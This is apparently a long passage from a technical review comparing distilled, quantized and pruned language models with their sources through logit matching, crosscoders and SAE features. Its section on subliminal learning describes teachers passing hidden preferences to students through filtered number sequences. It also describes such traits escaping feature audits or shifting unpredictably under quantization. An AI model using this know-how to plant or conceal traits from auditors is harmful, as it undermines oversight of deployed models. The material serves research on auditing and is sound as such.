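Nielsen and colleagues tested whether the choice of loss matters in practice. They trained some students to minimise the KL divergence from a teacher, and others to minimise either the absolute or the squared differences between the logits. For each kind of student they used five teachers, with five students per teacher, on three sets of data:

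- Synthetic: points in a plane, arranged in spirals and divided into seven classes. Teacher and student were small networks with two dimensions in the final layer.
- CIFAR-100: small photographs in 100 classes. The teacher was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and the student was the smaller ResNet-18. Both had 50 dimensions in the final layer.
- SUB: generated pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 altered attributes, such as the colour of the crest. Teacher and student were small networks on top of DINOv2, with ten dimensions in the final layer.

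| Data | Loss | Accuracy | KL divergence | Logit distance | Mean canonical correlation | Representational distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL | 99.9% | 0.046 | 77 | 0.58 | 6.1 |
| | absolute logit | 99.9% | 0.006 | 2.9 | 0.999 | 0.17 |
| | squared logit | 99.9% | 0.002 | 3.2 | 0.999 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 48.0% | 1.29 | 23.5 | 0.52 | 88 |
| | absolute logit | 49.2% | 1.33 | 17.0 | 0.77 | 4.6 |
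| | squared logit | 49.3% | 1.32 | 17.1 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| SUB | KL | 92.9% | 0.65 | 373 | 0.42 | 3,100 |
| | absolute logit | 92.2% | 0.15 | 34 | 0.99 | 10 |
| | squared logit | 91.9% | 0.17 | 32 | 0.99 | 1.6 |

The teachers' accuracies were 99.9%, 54.0% and 91.5%. For the synthetic data, the paper's main text gives the KL students' representational distance as 49.5 instead of 6.1. Either figure is far worse than the logit students'.

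The choice of loss function hardly affected the students' accuracy, but it did affect how similar they were to their teachers. On SUB, students trained with the KL loss classified birds slightly better than their teachers, yet their mean canonical correlation with the teachers was only 0.42.

SUB also allows a direct test of whether students learn their teachers' concepts. The teachers had learned the attributes along with the classes, and a linear classifier on their final activations identified the right attribute in 92% of pictures. The students learned only from the teachers' outputs for the 33 classes. The same kind of classifier reached 75% on students trained on absolute logit differences, 72% on those trained on squared differences, and 5.5% on the KL students, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. Evidently the logits of unlikely classes contained much of the information about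 attributes, and the KL students did not learn it.

These results do not show that students with equally good outputs can have very different features. On the synthetic data and on SUB, the KL students were further from their teachers than the logit students even in KL divergence, the quantity they were trained to minimise, so some of their disadvantage may come from a loss that is harder to optimise rather than from the lack of a guarantee. The KL divergences were nearly equal only on CIFAR-100, where the mean canonical correlation was still lower for the KL students (0.52) than for the others (about 0.77). But a KL divergence of 1.3 is large, so this comparison does not test students whose outputs nearly match their teachers' either. A better test would train both kinds of student to the same small KL divergence and then compare their activations.

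In another experiment on SUB, Nielsen and colleagues varied the width of the student's final layer from two to ten dimensions. The KL students matched the teacher's accuracy with three dimensions, and adding more hardly improved their recognition of attributes. The logit students needed at least six dimensions to match the teacher's accuracy, but their recognition of attributes improved considerably with width.

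A narrower student cannot fully match the logits of a teacher that uses all its dimensions. Suppose the teacher has ten dimensions and the student six. Ten numbers measure how much the teacher's logits vary in each direction, and the smallest possible d² is the sum of the four smallest. Distillation into a smaller model often uses a narrower student, which may match the teacher's likely outputs well but must lose some of the linear structure of the final layer.

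Matching logits may also be undesirable. If the teacher's scores for unlikely tokens are mostly noise, a student trained on logit distance will use capacity to copy that noise. This could be a serious problem for language models, where nearly all tokens are unlikely at any given position. Nielsen and colleagues did not distil any language models, so it is unclear how well the logit loss would work with a large vocabulary.

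### Earlier layers and language models

Both papers by Nielsen and colleagues cover only the final layer, whereas the dictionaries, stitches and crosscoders discussed earlier mostly compare middle layers. Two networks with exactly equal outputs can still have different activations in their middle layers. A network can apply an invertible nonlinear transformation in one layer and undo it in a later one, which changes the activations in between but not the outputs.

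Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove a partial result for earlier layers. Suppose training determines the network's outputs completely, and the layers after the one in question stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then two training runs that both reach the optimum have nearly the same activations at that layer, up to a rotation, reflection or shift. The remaining error is at most

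cΔ√(2L + L²)

where c and Δ do not depend on the model. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, L is 0 and so is the error. But the limit grows quickly, to 0.14cΔ for a distortion of 1% and 0.46cΔ for 10%. Nelson and colleagues note that common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances, but they concede that the condition is hard to test. The result also compares runs that optimise the same objective, so it does not cover a student that only approximates its teacher.

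The closest evidence from real language models is in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026), which compares ten independently trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. As in RSA, Picozzi compared the models by their distances between texts. The average score was 0.88 for distances between next-token distributions, but 0.62 for middle-layer activations and 0.61 for last-layer activations. Models can evidently match closely in which texts get similar predictions while matching less closely in which texts get similar activations.

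This does not test linear identifiability, because two models could score 0.61 even if a linear map connected them perfectly, if that map stretched some directions more than others. The outputs were also not nearly equal. For models with the same tokenizer, Picozzi reports median distances of 0.30 to 0.71 between their predictions for the same text, where the maximum is about 1.41.

A derivative may still share its source's features, even though matching outputs don't guarantee it. Nearly unchanged weights are a separate reason to expect a copy to keep its source's features. This reason doesn't apply to a student that started from other weights, so a low KL divergence from its teacher is weak evidence that it shares the teacher's features, and researchers have to compare the two models' activations directly.

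## Language models distilled onto another base model

Many released distilled models take their starting weights from one model, the base, and learn from text generated by another, the teacher. Even a direct comparison of such a student with its teacher can mislead, because the base may already have had some of the features they share. The student would also match its base closely even if distillation had taught it nothing.

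### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025 with six smaller students, which it had made by fine-tuning models from Alibaba and Meta:

| Student | Base | Developer of the base |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Alibaba |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Alibaba |
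| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Meta |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Meta |

The students' weights do not come from R1, which was built on a different base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, but some of their behaviour does. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) detects R1's signature in the outputs of the two smallest students but not in those of their base models.

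The students learned from about 800,000 samples curated with R1, according to the model cards that *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites. This is evidently the set of 804,745 samples that DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Three quarters of the samples concern mathematics or code. An intermediate version of R1 wrote the reasoning samples, and DeepSeek kept only those with correct answers. The remaining 178,000 or so general samples came partly from the fine-tuning data of the older DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek also trained R1 on this set before a last round of reinforcement learning (training by reward). R1 and its students may therefore share some features because they learned from the same text, rather than because the students got them from R1.

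Which model to compare a student with depends on the question. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares the students with instruction-tuned models of the same sizes to separate the effect of R1's reasoning text from that of ordinary chat training. Researchers tracing features need the exact weights each student started from.

### What changes between base and student

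Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders on the 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen students, each paired with its base model. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and used activations from the middle of both models. Half of the 400 million training tokens came from R1's reasoning on mathematics, science and code, and half from general text.

The researchers looked for features exclusive to one model using the normalized relative norm (NRN), their version of the relative decoder norm. For each feature, the NRN is the student's decoder length divided by the sum of the two models' decoder lengths, where length is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. Shared features have an NRN near 0.5, and features exclusive to the student have one near 1.

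Most features had an NRN near 0.5, and the number of features fell off exponentially towards both ends of the range. The 100 features most specific to the student included some for self-reflection, which responded where the model stops to question its reasoning, often with the word "wait". Others responded where the model checks a calculation.

The 100 features most specific to the base model sometimes responded to reasoning too. Baek and Tegmark believe these only represent the word "wait", since steering with them did not make the base model correct itself more. Alternatively, the two models may use the same concept at different tokens, an explanation Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave for matching pairs of exclusive features. The crosscoders also used the standard sparsity penalty, which can make a shared feature look exclusive.

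To test whether the features affect behaviour, Baek and Tegmark set to zero the most frequently active features with an NRN above 0.5 and measured the change in the logits of words that mark a step in reasoning, such as "Wait", "Therefore", "Alternatively" and "But". The logits fell clearly in the students and hardly changed in the base models. Part of this difference follows from how the features were chosen, because an NRN above 0.5 means the removed vectors are longer in the student. Steering gives more direct evidence, although only from a few examples. Adding one feature's direction made a student repeatedly check the answer to 5 − 1, and adding another made it solve a number sequence with much less hesitation.

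A feature labelled a "reasoning feature" may still not detect reasoning itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected SAE features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text without any reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and data, this activated 45% to 90% of the features. The remaining features failed other tests, for example by not activating when the same reasoning was expressed in different words. A self-reflection feature in an R1 student could likewise respond mainly to "wait" and similar words, which any model trained on R1's text would need to represent.

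Baek and Tegmark also suggest that larger students have more features of their own, because the average NRN was markedly higher for the 14B model. This is weak evidence, because there are only three models and an average can rise when many features shift slightly, without any new ones. The 14B student also started from a general model, while the two smaller students started from models specialised in mathematics, so distillation on mathematical reasoning may have had more to change in the 14B model regardless of its size.

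The same problem affects their comparison of how the models arrange concepts. If a model represents the relation between "man" and "woman" in the same way as that between "king" and "queen", the four activations form a parallelogram. For activations a, b, c and d, the departure from this shape is

‖a − b − c + d‖ / √(‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + ‖c‖² + ‖d‖²)

At 1.5B the base generally did better than the student, while at 14B the student did better on every relation tested.

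### How to tell whether a feature came from the teacher

Comparing a student with its base shows what distillation changed, but not whether the change made the student more like its teacher. R1 may represent self-reflection quite differently from a Qwen model that has learned to predict R1's text. Adding the teacher to the comparison is not enough, because student and teacher may have been alike before distillation. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) compared R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with three teachers from the same model family before distilling from them. The average CKA was already about 0.99 over the first 25 of 28 layers.

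A controlled comparison would therefore need five models: the student, its base, the teacher, a copy of the base fine-tuned on a different teacher's text, and an unrelated model. Suppose we take 1,000 of the teacher's features and count how many have a match in each of the others. The numbers here are invented:

| Model compared with the teacher | Matches | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 540 | features that most models share |
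| Base of the student | 560 | features present before distillation |
| Base fine-tuned on another teacher's text | 610 | features that any similar text would add |
| Student | 620 | all of these, and any specific to this teacher |

The student matches 60 more of the teacher's features than its base does, but 50 of those would have appeared with the other teacher too, which leaves only about 10 to attribute to this teacher. Two dictionaries of the same model can easily differ by more than 10 matches, so each count would have to be repeated with several dictionaries. The case that the student inherited features from this teacher would be much stronger if the control had only 565 matches.

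Most of the models this design needs for the R1 students already exist. The weights of R1, the students and their bases are public, and there are plenty of unrelated models. Researchers would still have to train the control on another teacher's answers to the same questions, and that teacher must not have learned from R1. The comparison with R1 would also take a lot of compute, since R1 has 671 billion parameters.

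### Studies that include the teacher

Image classifiers are a simpler case because the students can start from random weights instead of another base model. In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) trained 20 large teachers, 20 small students and 20 baselines with the students' architecture but no teacher. They took the 50 main directions of variation in each model's final activations and grouped those that correlated across models into features. Students shared 170 of these features with teachers, while baselines shared 96 with teachers.

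Distillation therefore made the students' features more like the teachers'. However, the students learned from probabilities, which carry more information than text. The study also had no second kind of teacher for comparison, so part of the gain may come from learning from graded probabilities in general. Kang and Kim find that students, like teachers, rely on fewer features per image than baselines do (about 60 compared with 71).

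Other studies show that a student can lack parts of its teacher's computation. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared how GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT2, which has half as many layers, continue a sequence of numbers. GPT-2 has an attention head that detects repeated elements, but they found no such head in DistilGPT2. The student also relied more heavily on fewer components. They found similar changes in Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, which Nvidia made by removing layers from Llama 3.1 8B and then distilling from it. A student can therefore reorganise its teacher's computation even when its weights come from the teacher. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that, in small artificial networks, students failed to learn all of the teacher's neurons even when they were as wide as the teacher. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a training objective that aligns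 selected parts of the two models, on the grounds that training on outputs alone does not determine how the student computes them.

For language models, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* comes closest to the controlled comparison. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities are the target at each token. The study used R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the student and distilled it separately from three teachers. For each teacher, it trained one crosscoder on the student before distillation, the student after distillation, and the teacher. It counts a feature as the teacher's own if the teacher accounts for more than half of the feature's total decoder length across the three models.

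| Teacher | Teacher's own features | Share of the teacher's lead in accuracy that the student gained |
|---|---|---|
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 0 | 80% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 42 | 26% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30 | 9% |

None of the teachers' own features passed to the student. The student's average share of the decoder length on these features was 0.19 both before and after distillation.

On each token, a crosscoder computes one strength per feature for all the models together, so it cannot show which of them uses the feature. The study therefore fed one version of the student into both student inputs while keeping the teacher's input fixed, then repeated this with the other version. No feature appeared or disappeared, and activation frequency changed by less than 20% for over 98% of the frequently used features. The largest changes under JustRL moved the student towards its teacher. For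 example, a feature for "Wait" became active 35% less often, and it was 34% less active in the teacher than in the original student.

The study concludes that on-policy distillation only changes how the student uses features it already shares with the teacher, but the table suggests a more cautious reading. The student that learned most had a teacher with no features of its own to pass on, and the student of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B hardly changed. The teachers' own features that the study describes concerned things like place names, religious texts and the dates of web posts, whereas the training questions were all mathematical. All three teachers also belong to the same R1 family as the student, and JustRL is a fine-tuned version of the model it taught, so a more distant teacher might have more to pass on.

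Another experiment, like DeepSeek's distillation, used text written by the teacher. Fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 704 solutions from a 4B teacher barely changed the number of strongly teacher-specific features, which went from 24 to 25. It also changed how the student used shared features. Adding those changes to the activations of a student without this fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 18.6% to 21.3%, while assigning the same changes to the wrong features did not help. But 704 samples is far fewer than DeepSeek's 800,000, and the study cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did create new features. It is still unknown whether the R1 students acquired any of R1's own features.

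### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on traits that its text does not appear to contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They had a teacher that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, removed anything that referred to the trait, and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), the trait did not transfer between independently initialized models, and Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the starting weights that the teacher and student shared.

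A simplified case shows why these matter. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + εΔ the teacher's weights after a little training on the trait. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original ones by about εJΔ, where the matrix J contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. If the student starts at θ₀ and minimises half the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its first step is ηεJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with the teacher's own change is

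(ηεJᵀJΔ)·Δ = ηε‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs, and it moves towards that change whenever the change affects the outputs. The argument does not apply to a student with different starting weights, because its J is different and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced the effect to a single direction in the activations. They gave the teacher its preference through a system prompt (an instruction before the conversation) and measured the average shift this caused in its activations. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Adding the student's shift to the original model reproduced the preference, and undoing it in the student removed more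 than half the effect. These directions seem specific to each model. Steering OLMo with its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written when given the same trait.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the prompt used in training but in 13% without it, close to the original 9%. A feature comparison on ordinary text could easily miss a trait like this.

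Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights. They also used number sequences and small models from two families to test which shared properties matter for transfer. A run counts in the table if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did.

| Family | Shared by teacher's and student's base | Runs above all controls | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
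|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | training data only | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Starting from the same trained model makes a large difference. Sharing "starting weights", which here means the random weights before any training, is not strictly necessary, and in OLMo it helped no more than sharing the training data. Part of the weaker transfer may work through the numbers themselves. In Pythia, random sequences that copied only how often the teacher used each number kept 40% to 92% of the same-model effect.

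Sharing a base model no longer gave a consistent advantage in on-policy distillation, where animal preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In this method, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, which can include the probability of the animal's name even if the text never mentions it. When the student learned from only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, excluding animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer.

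These results suggest that the features a student inherits depend on whether it shares its teacher's base. A student that starts from its teacher's base may acquire directions for concepts that never appear in the training text. The two models also have the same coordinates, so researchers can compare the directions without fitting a map. The R1 students started from Qwen and Llama and learned only from R1's text, so they probably acquired little from R1 that isn't visible in that text. They had to represent what they learned with the features and coordinates of their own bases.

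The same reasoning applies to the feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in a later DeepSeek student built on Qwen3-8B. If Qwen3-8B already has the feature, the student most likely inherited it. If not, the next step would be to search the training text for political content before attributing the feature to hidden transfer from R1.

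## Feature survival in quantized models

A quantized copy is much easier to compare with its source than a distilled student is with its teacher. Plain rounding keeps the architecture and the tokenizer, and it nearly keeps the coordinates, so researchers can apply the source's own SAE to both models on the same tokens. Feature 12 is then the same direction in both models, so they need neither a map nor a second dictionary with its own random seed. (If a method rotates the model first, as QuaRot does, they have to undo the rotation.)

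### One frozen SAE for both models

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, used frozen SAEs, meaning SAEs whose weights stay fixed, to compare Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with copies rounded to between 8 and 4 bits. The rounding treats one output channel at a time, that is, all the weights that feed one output coordinate of a layer. For b bits, the step is

s = max|w| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

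and each weight moves to the nearest multiple of s. Here is the result for a channel with four weights:

| Bits | Step | 0.63 | −0.30 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.005 | 0.630 | −0.298 | 0.109 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 0.020 | 0.630 | −0.305 | 0.102 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.630 | −0.270 | 0.090 | 0 |

Each bit removed roughly doubles the quantization step, which is the gap between adjacent values a weight can take. The largest weight in a channel sets the step for the whole channel, so at 4 bits the smallest weight rounds to zero. Duan rounded only the attention and feed-forward weights.

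Duan used public SAEs for layer 4 of Pythia and layer 12 of Gemma. Duan ran each model and its copies on the same Wikipedia text, 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma, and computed the Pearson correlation between each feature's activation strengths in the source and in the copy. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5.

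A simple model helps to interpret these bands. If rounding adds random noise to a feature's strength, and the noise is n times as large as the feature's own variation, the correlation is

1 / √(1 + n²)

A feature then survives if n is below about 0.48 and is damaged if n is above about 1.73. So even a surviving feature can have noise nearly half as large as its signal. The measure also doesn't depend on scale, so a feature that became half as strong on every token would still score 1.

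The last column of the results gives the change in perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the next-token loss, and lower is better.

| Model | Bits | Survived | Degraded | Damaged | Mean correlation | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% | 0.98 | +1.0% |
| | 7 | 86.3% | 13.7% | 0% | 0.96 | +2.3% |
| | 6 | 62.4% | 36.6% | 1.0% | 0.89 | +14.7% |
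| | 5 | 38.0% | 49.5% | 12.6% | 0.78 | +71% |
| | 4 | 14.5% | 47.8% | 37.7% | 0.58 | +371% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | 0.97 | +2.6% |
| | 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | 0.94 | −5.6% |
| | 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | 0.89 | +4.0% |
| | 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | 0.76 | +17.7% |
| | 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | 0.49 | +46% |

Features become less precise before they disappear. At 6 bits, about half of Gemma's features fall below the survival threshold, but none counts as damaged. The survival rate at 6 bits depends heavily on that threshold. Gemma's median correlation was 0.903, almost exactly at the threshold. For Pythia, the survival rate would rise from 62% to 80% with a threshold of 0.8 and fall to 44% with a threshold of 0.95.

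The choice of layer matters even more. At layer 2 of the same Pythia copies, 99.95% of features survived at 6 bits and 94.7% at 5 bits. Duan takes this as a sign that the pattern is not specific to one layer, but the size of the effect clearly depends on the layer. Rounding errors probably accumulate from layer to layer, so later layers are affected more.

These rates also show that a fixed threshold would be a poor test of identity. The 4-bit Pythia is a copy of its source, but its features correlate with the originals at only 0.58 on average, lower than the 0.74 that Wang and colleagues found between Pythia and Mamba. However, Wang and colleagues searched for each feature's best partner, while Duan allowed only one candidate.

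### When perplexity improves

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity fell by 5.6% while 18.7% of its features degraded. Duan measured this in separate blocks of 256 tokens, then repeated the test with windows of 2,048 tokens. Perplexity again fell at 7 bits, by 6.5%, and this time also at 6 bits, by 3.5%, where only half the features survive. The improvement at 7 bits recurred in five samples of text, so it was not due to chance. Duan suggests that mild rounding may act as a regulariser, which would make the model fit its training data less closely, but does not test this.

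Gemma's perplexity was already suspiciously high before any rounding, at 459 in short blocks and 46 in long windows. On text from the same collection, *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) measured 9.0 for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.8 for the one-billion-parameter Granite-4.0-H-1B. Different tokenizers make these figures hard to compare, but are unlikely to explain a gap this large. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports a similar value of 410 for Gemma-2-2B and tentatively attributes it to the short context, but Llama 3.2 1B scored 17.7 in the same paper.

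Gemma was therefore probably not running normally in either study. An improvement from that state is weak evidence about a model that works properly, and Duan's survival rates for Gemma come from the same setup that produced the perplexity of 459. The Pythia results are more reliable. At 7 bits, Pythia's perplexity rose by only 2.3% while 13.7% of its features degraded, so a small change in perplexity can accompany considerable feature degradation.

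### Which features survive

Duan could predict which features would survive at 6 bits from four statistics of the original model: how rarely a feature is active, its average strength, its peak strength, and the ratio of peak to average. The prediction ranked a surviving feature above a non-surviving one 92% of the time for Pythia and 97% for Gemma. Peak strength was the best single predictor. Survival rose from 13% in the quarter of Pythia features with the lowest peaks to 96% in the quarter with the highest, and from 5% to 92% in Gemma.

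This agrees with the noise model, in which the same amount of noise harms a weak signal more. Rare features were no more fragile than common ones of similar strength, and if anything survived better. The separate weights of the other three statistics (peak, average and their ratio) mean little, because the logarithm of the ratio is the logarithm of the peak minus the logarithm of the average.

Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, degraded mostly the same features as rounding. Duan removed the smallest 16–18% of weights, enough to raise perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding did. The sets of features that the two methods degraded had a Jaccard similarity of 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma, compared with about 0.24 and 0.37 for independent sets of the same sizes. In Gemma, rounding degraded 49% of the features and pruning 61%, so 0.79 is practically the highest possible value, and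 pruning degraded nearly every feature that rounding did. A list of degraded features therefore mainly identifies the weak ones, and is little help in working out how a developer compressed the model.

### SAEs on pruned models

Two other studies tested dictionaries on pruned models, with somewhat different results. Both used Wanda, which removes a weight if the product of its size and the typical size of its input is small.

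In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma's residual stream, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the original model explained 87% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, and a new SAE trained on the pruned model explained 88%. Replacing the activations with the original SAE's reconstructions changed the pruned model's predictions less than using the new SAE's reconstructions, with a KL divergence of 0.11 against 0.22. In the feed-forward outputs, the new SAE explained 75% of the variance and the original SAE explained 63%.

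These scores measure whole reconstructions, so they do not show whether each feature is active on the same tokens as before. Gupte and colleagues also evaluated every SAE only on the pruned models, so their results do not show how much pruning worsened the original SAE's performance. They did not test quantization.

An SAE can reconstruct a model's activations well even when the model no longer works. Borobia and colleagues found that an official SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model and only 2.4% after the pruning method Wanda had removed half the weights, although the model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020.

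Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the pruned models and matched decoder vectors. After Wanda removed 30% of the weights, 67% of features matched in Gemma 3 1B and 79% in Gemma 2 2B. Two SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds shared only 1–4% of their features. They treat this low figure as a lower bound that confirms their result, but it should be closer to an upper bound, since a pruned model can hardly resemble its source more than the source resembles itself. The match rates after pruning were probably higher because the SAEs in that comparison had the same random starting weights.

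Shared starting weights might also explain their finding that rare features survive pruning far better than frequent ones. A rarely active feature receives few updates in training, so it may stay near its starting direction in both dictionaries. Duan's evidence about rare features avoids this problem because it uses the same SAE throughout.

Borobia and colleagues then removed features one at a time. Removing those with close matches affected the output no more than removing the others, with almost identical KL divergences (for example, 0.695 and 0.696). But they compared the results with the unmodified model's output, so most of the divergence probably came from the SAE's reconstruction error rather than from the removed feature. The test therefore cannot show whether surviving features matter more.

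### What the survival rates leave out

Duan counted only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens. These were 7,144 of Gemma's 16,384 features (44%) and 5,688 of Pythia's 32,768 (17%). The excluded features may include some that matter most for a safety audit, such as one for a rare kind of dangerous request.

Duan's rounding is also the simplest kind. Practical 4-bit methods usually compute a separate step for each small group of weights, so one large weight reduces precision only within its own group. NF4, a common 4-bit format, also spaces its sixteen levels to suit the typical distribution of weights. The damage in the files people use may therefore be smaller than the 4-bit rows in the table suggest.

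A third problem is that a frozen SAE can mismeasure a feature that the copy still uses. Suppose an SAE's encoder turns a feature on when a sum exceeds zero, and rounding lowers that sum by 0.3 on every token. A feature whose sum was 0.2 now appears inactive, although the difference between tokens with and without the concept is unchanged and later layers may still respond to it. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, found that NF4 shifted the average activations of Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B by 7–11% of their length, and 8-bit quantization shifted them by 2–3%. Refitting only the SAE's thresholds on the copy would help separate this effect from real damage. Duan did not steer with the features or remove them, so the study does not show whether a degraded feature has lost its function.

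### Steering directions at 4 bits

Results from steering experiments are more favourable. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, computed steering vectors for sentiment and answer length in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in their quantized copies. The cosine similarity between each original vector and its counterpart from the quantized copy was 0.989–0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945–0.990 with NF4.

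This is consistent with Duan's low correlations at 4 bits. A steering vector is an average over many examples, which cancels much of the noise on individual tokens. NF4 is also more precise than plain rounding, and the models were larger. Nobody has yet separated the effects of these three factors.

Vectors from the original model also work in its quantized copy. Makarov fitted maps that shift activations away from toxic text, either by one fixed vector or by an amount that depends on the token. Fitting most of these maps on the original rather than on the NF4 copy made no significant difference to how well they worked in the copy. Within the uncertainty, the transferred maps could have left more toxicity than maps fitted on the copy, by up to 14% of what the fixed vector leaves.

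A direction can survive quantization even if the model gets worse at other things. In Bhandari and Wade's experiments, before any steering, NF4 lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 54.5% to 36.5%, and 8-bit quantization lowered it to 48.0%. The other three models lost at most five percentage points.

Evidence on GPTQ and AWQ, another method that adapts the rounding to sample data, is less direct. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) tested both methods on factual recall in Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. According to Singh and colleagues, it found modest losses, which it traced to the last layers, and its 4-bit models were not consistently worse than its 8-bit ones. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that the number of neurons that are never active hardly changes at 4 or 8 bits, but a similar count does not show that the same neurons have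 the same functions. Neither study measures whether individual SAE features survive.

### The same direction with different behaviour

Even if a direction survives quantization, the behaviour connected with it can change. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a preference for pandas through subliminal learning from a teacher's number sequences. Other copies learned the preference from text about pandas, and control models learned from a neutral teacher's numbers. The table gives the average probability of answering "panda" when asked for a favourite animal, with two training runs for each kind of student.

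| Precision | Controls | Trained on numbers | Trained on panda text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 17% | 53%, 56% | 51%, 51% |
| 8 bits, HQQ | 17% | 57%, 57% | 52%, 52% |
| 4 bits, HQQ | 17% | 61%, 67% | 50%, 52% |
| 4 bits, NF4 | 18% | 28%, 30% | 53%, 51% |

HQQ is another quantization method that needs no sample data. At 4 bits, its rounding errors were within 4% of NF4's in size, but the two methods moved the hidden preference in opposite directions. This difference came from how the errors were arranged. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors within groups of 64 weights, the students' lead over the controls ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original size.

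Both methods preserved over 99% of the weight change from fine-tuning. Under HQQ, the direction that fine-tuning had added to the activations kept up to 98% of its strength, even though the preference grew. An auditor who found that direction in the original model could expect to find it in the quantized copy, but could not predict how strongly the copy would show the preference. The preference learned from panda text was stable, so the problem may be limited to weakly anchored traits, though the study covers only one trait in one model.

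### Rare words below 4 bits

Singh and colleagues tested how 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters behaved at lower precision. The models were in GGUF, the usual file format for running models on home computers. The researchers asked each model to define 429 rare English words and, separately, to write sentences containing them. Three models produced almost nothing usable at about 2.6 bits per weight, the lowest precision tested. Most models above three billion parameters kept nearly all their definitions. The models below two billion lost 20–67% of theirs at their lowest tested precision, but usually still wrote the words fluently.

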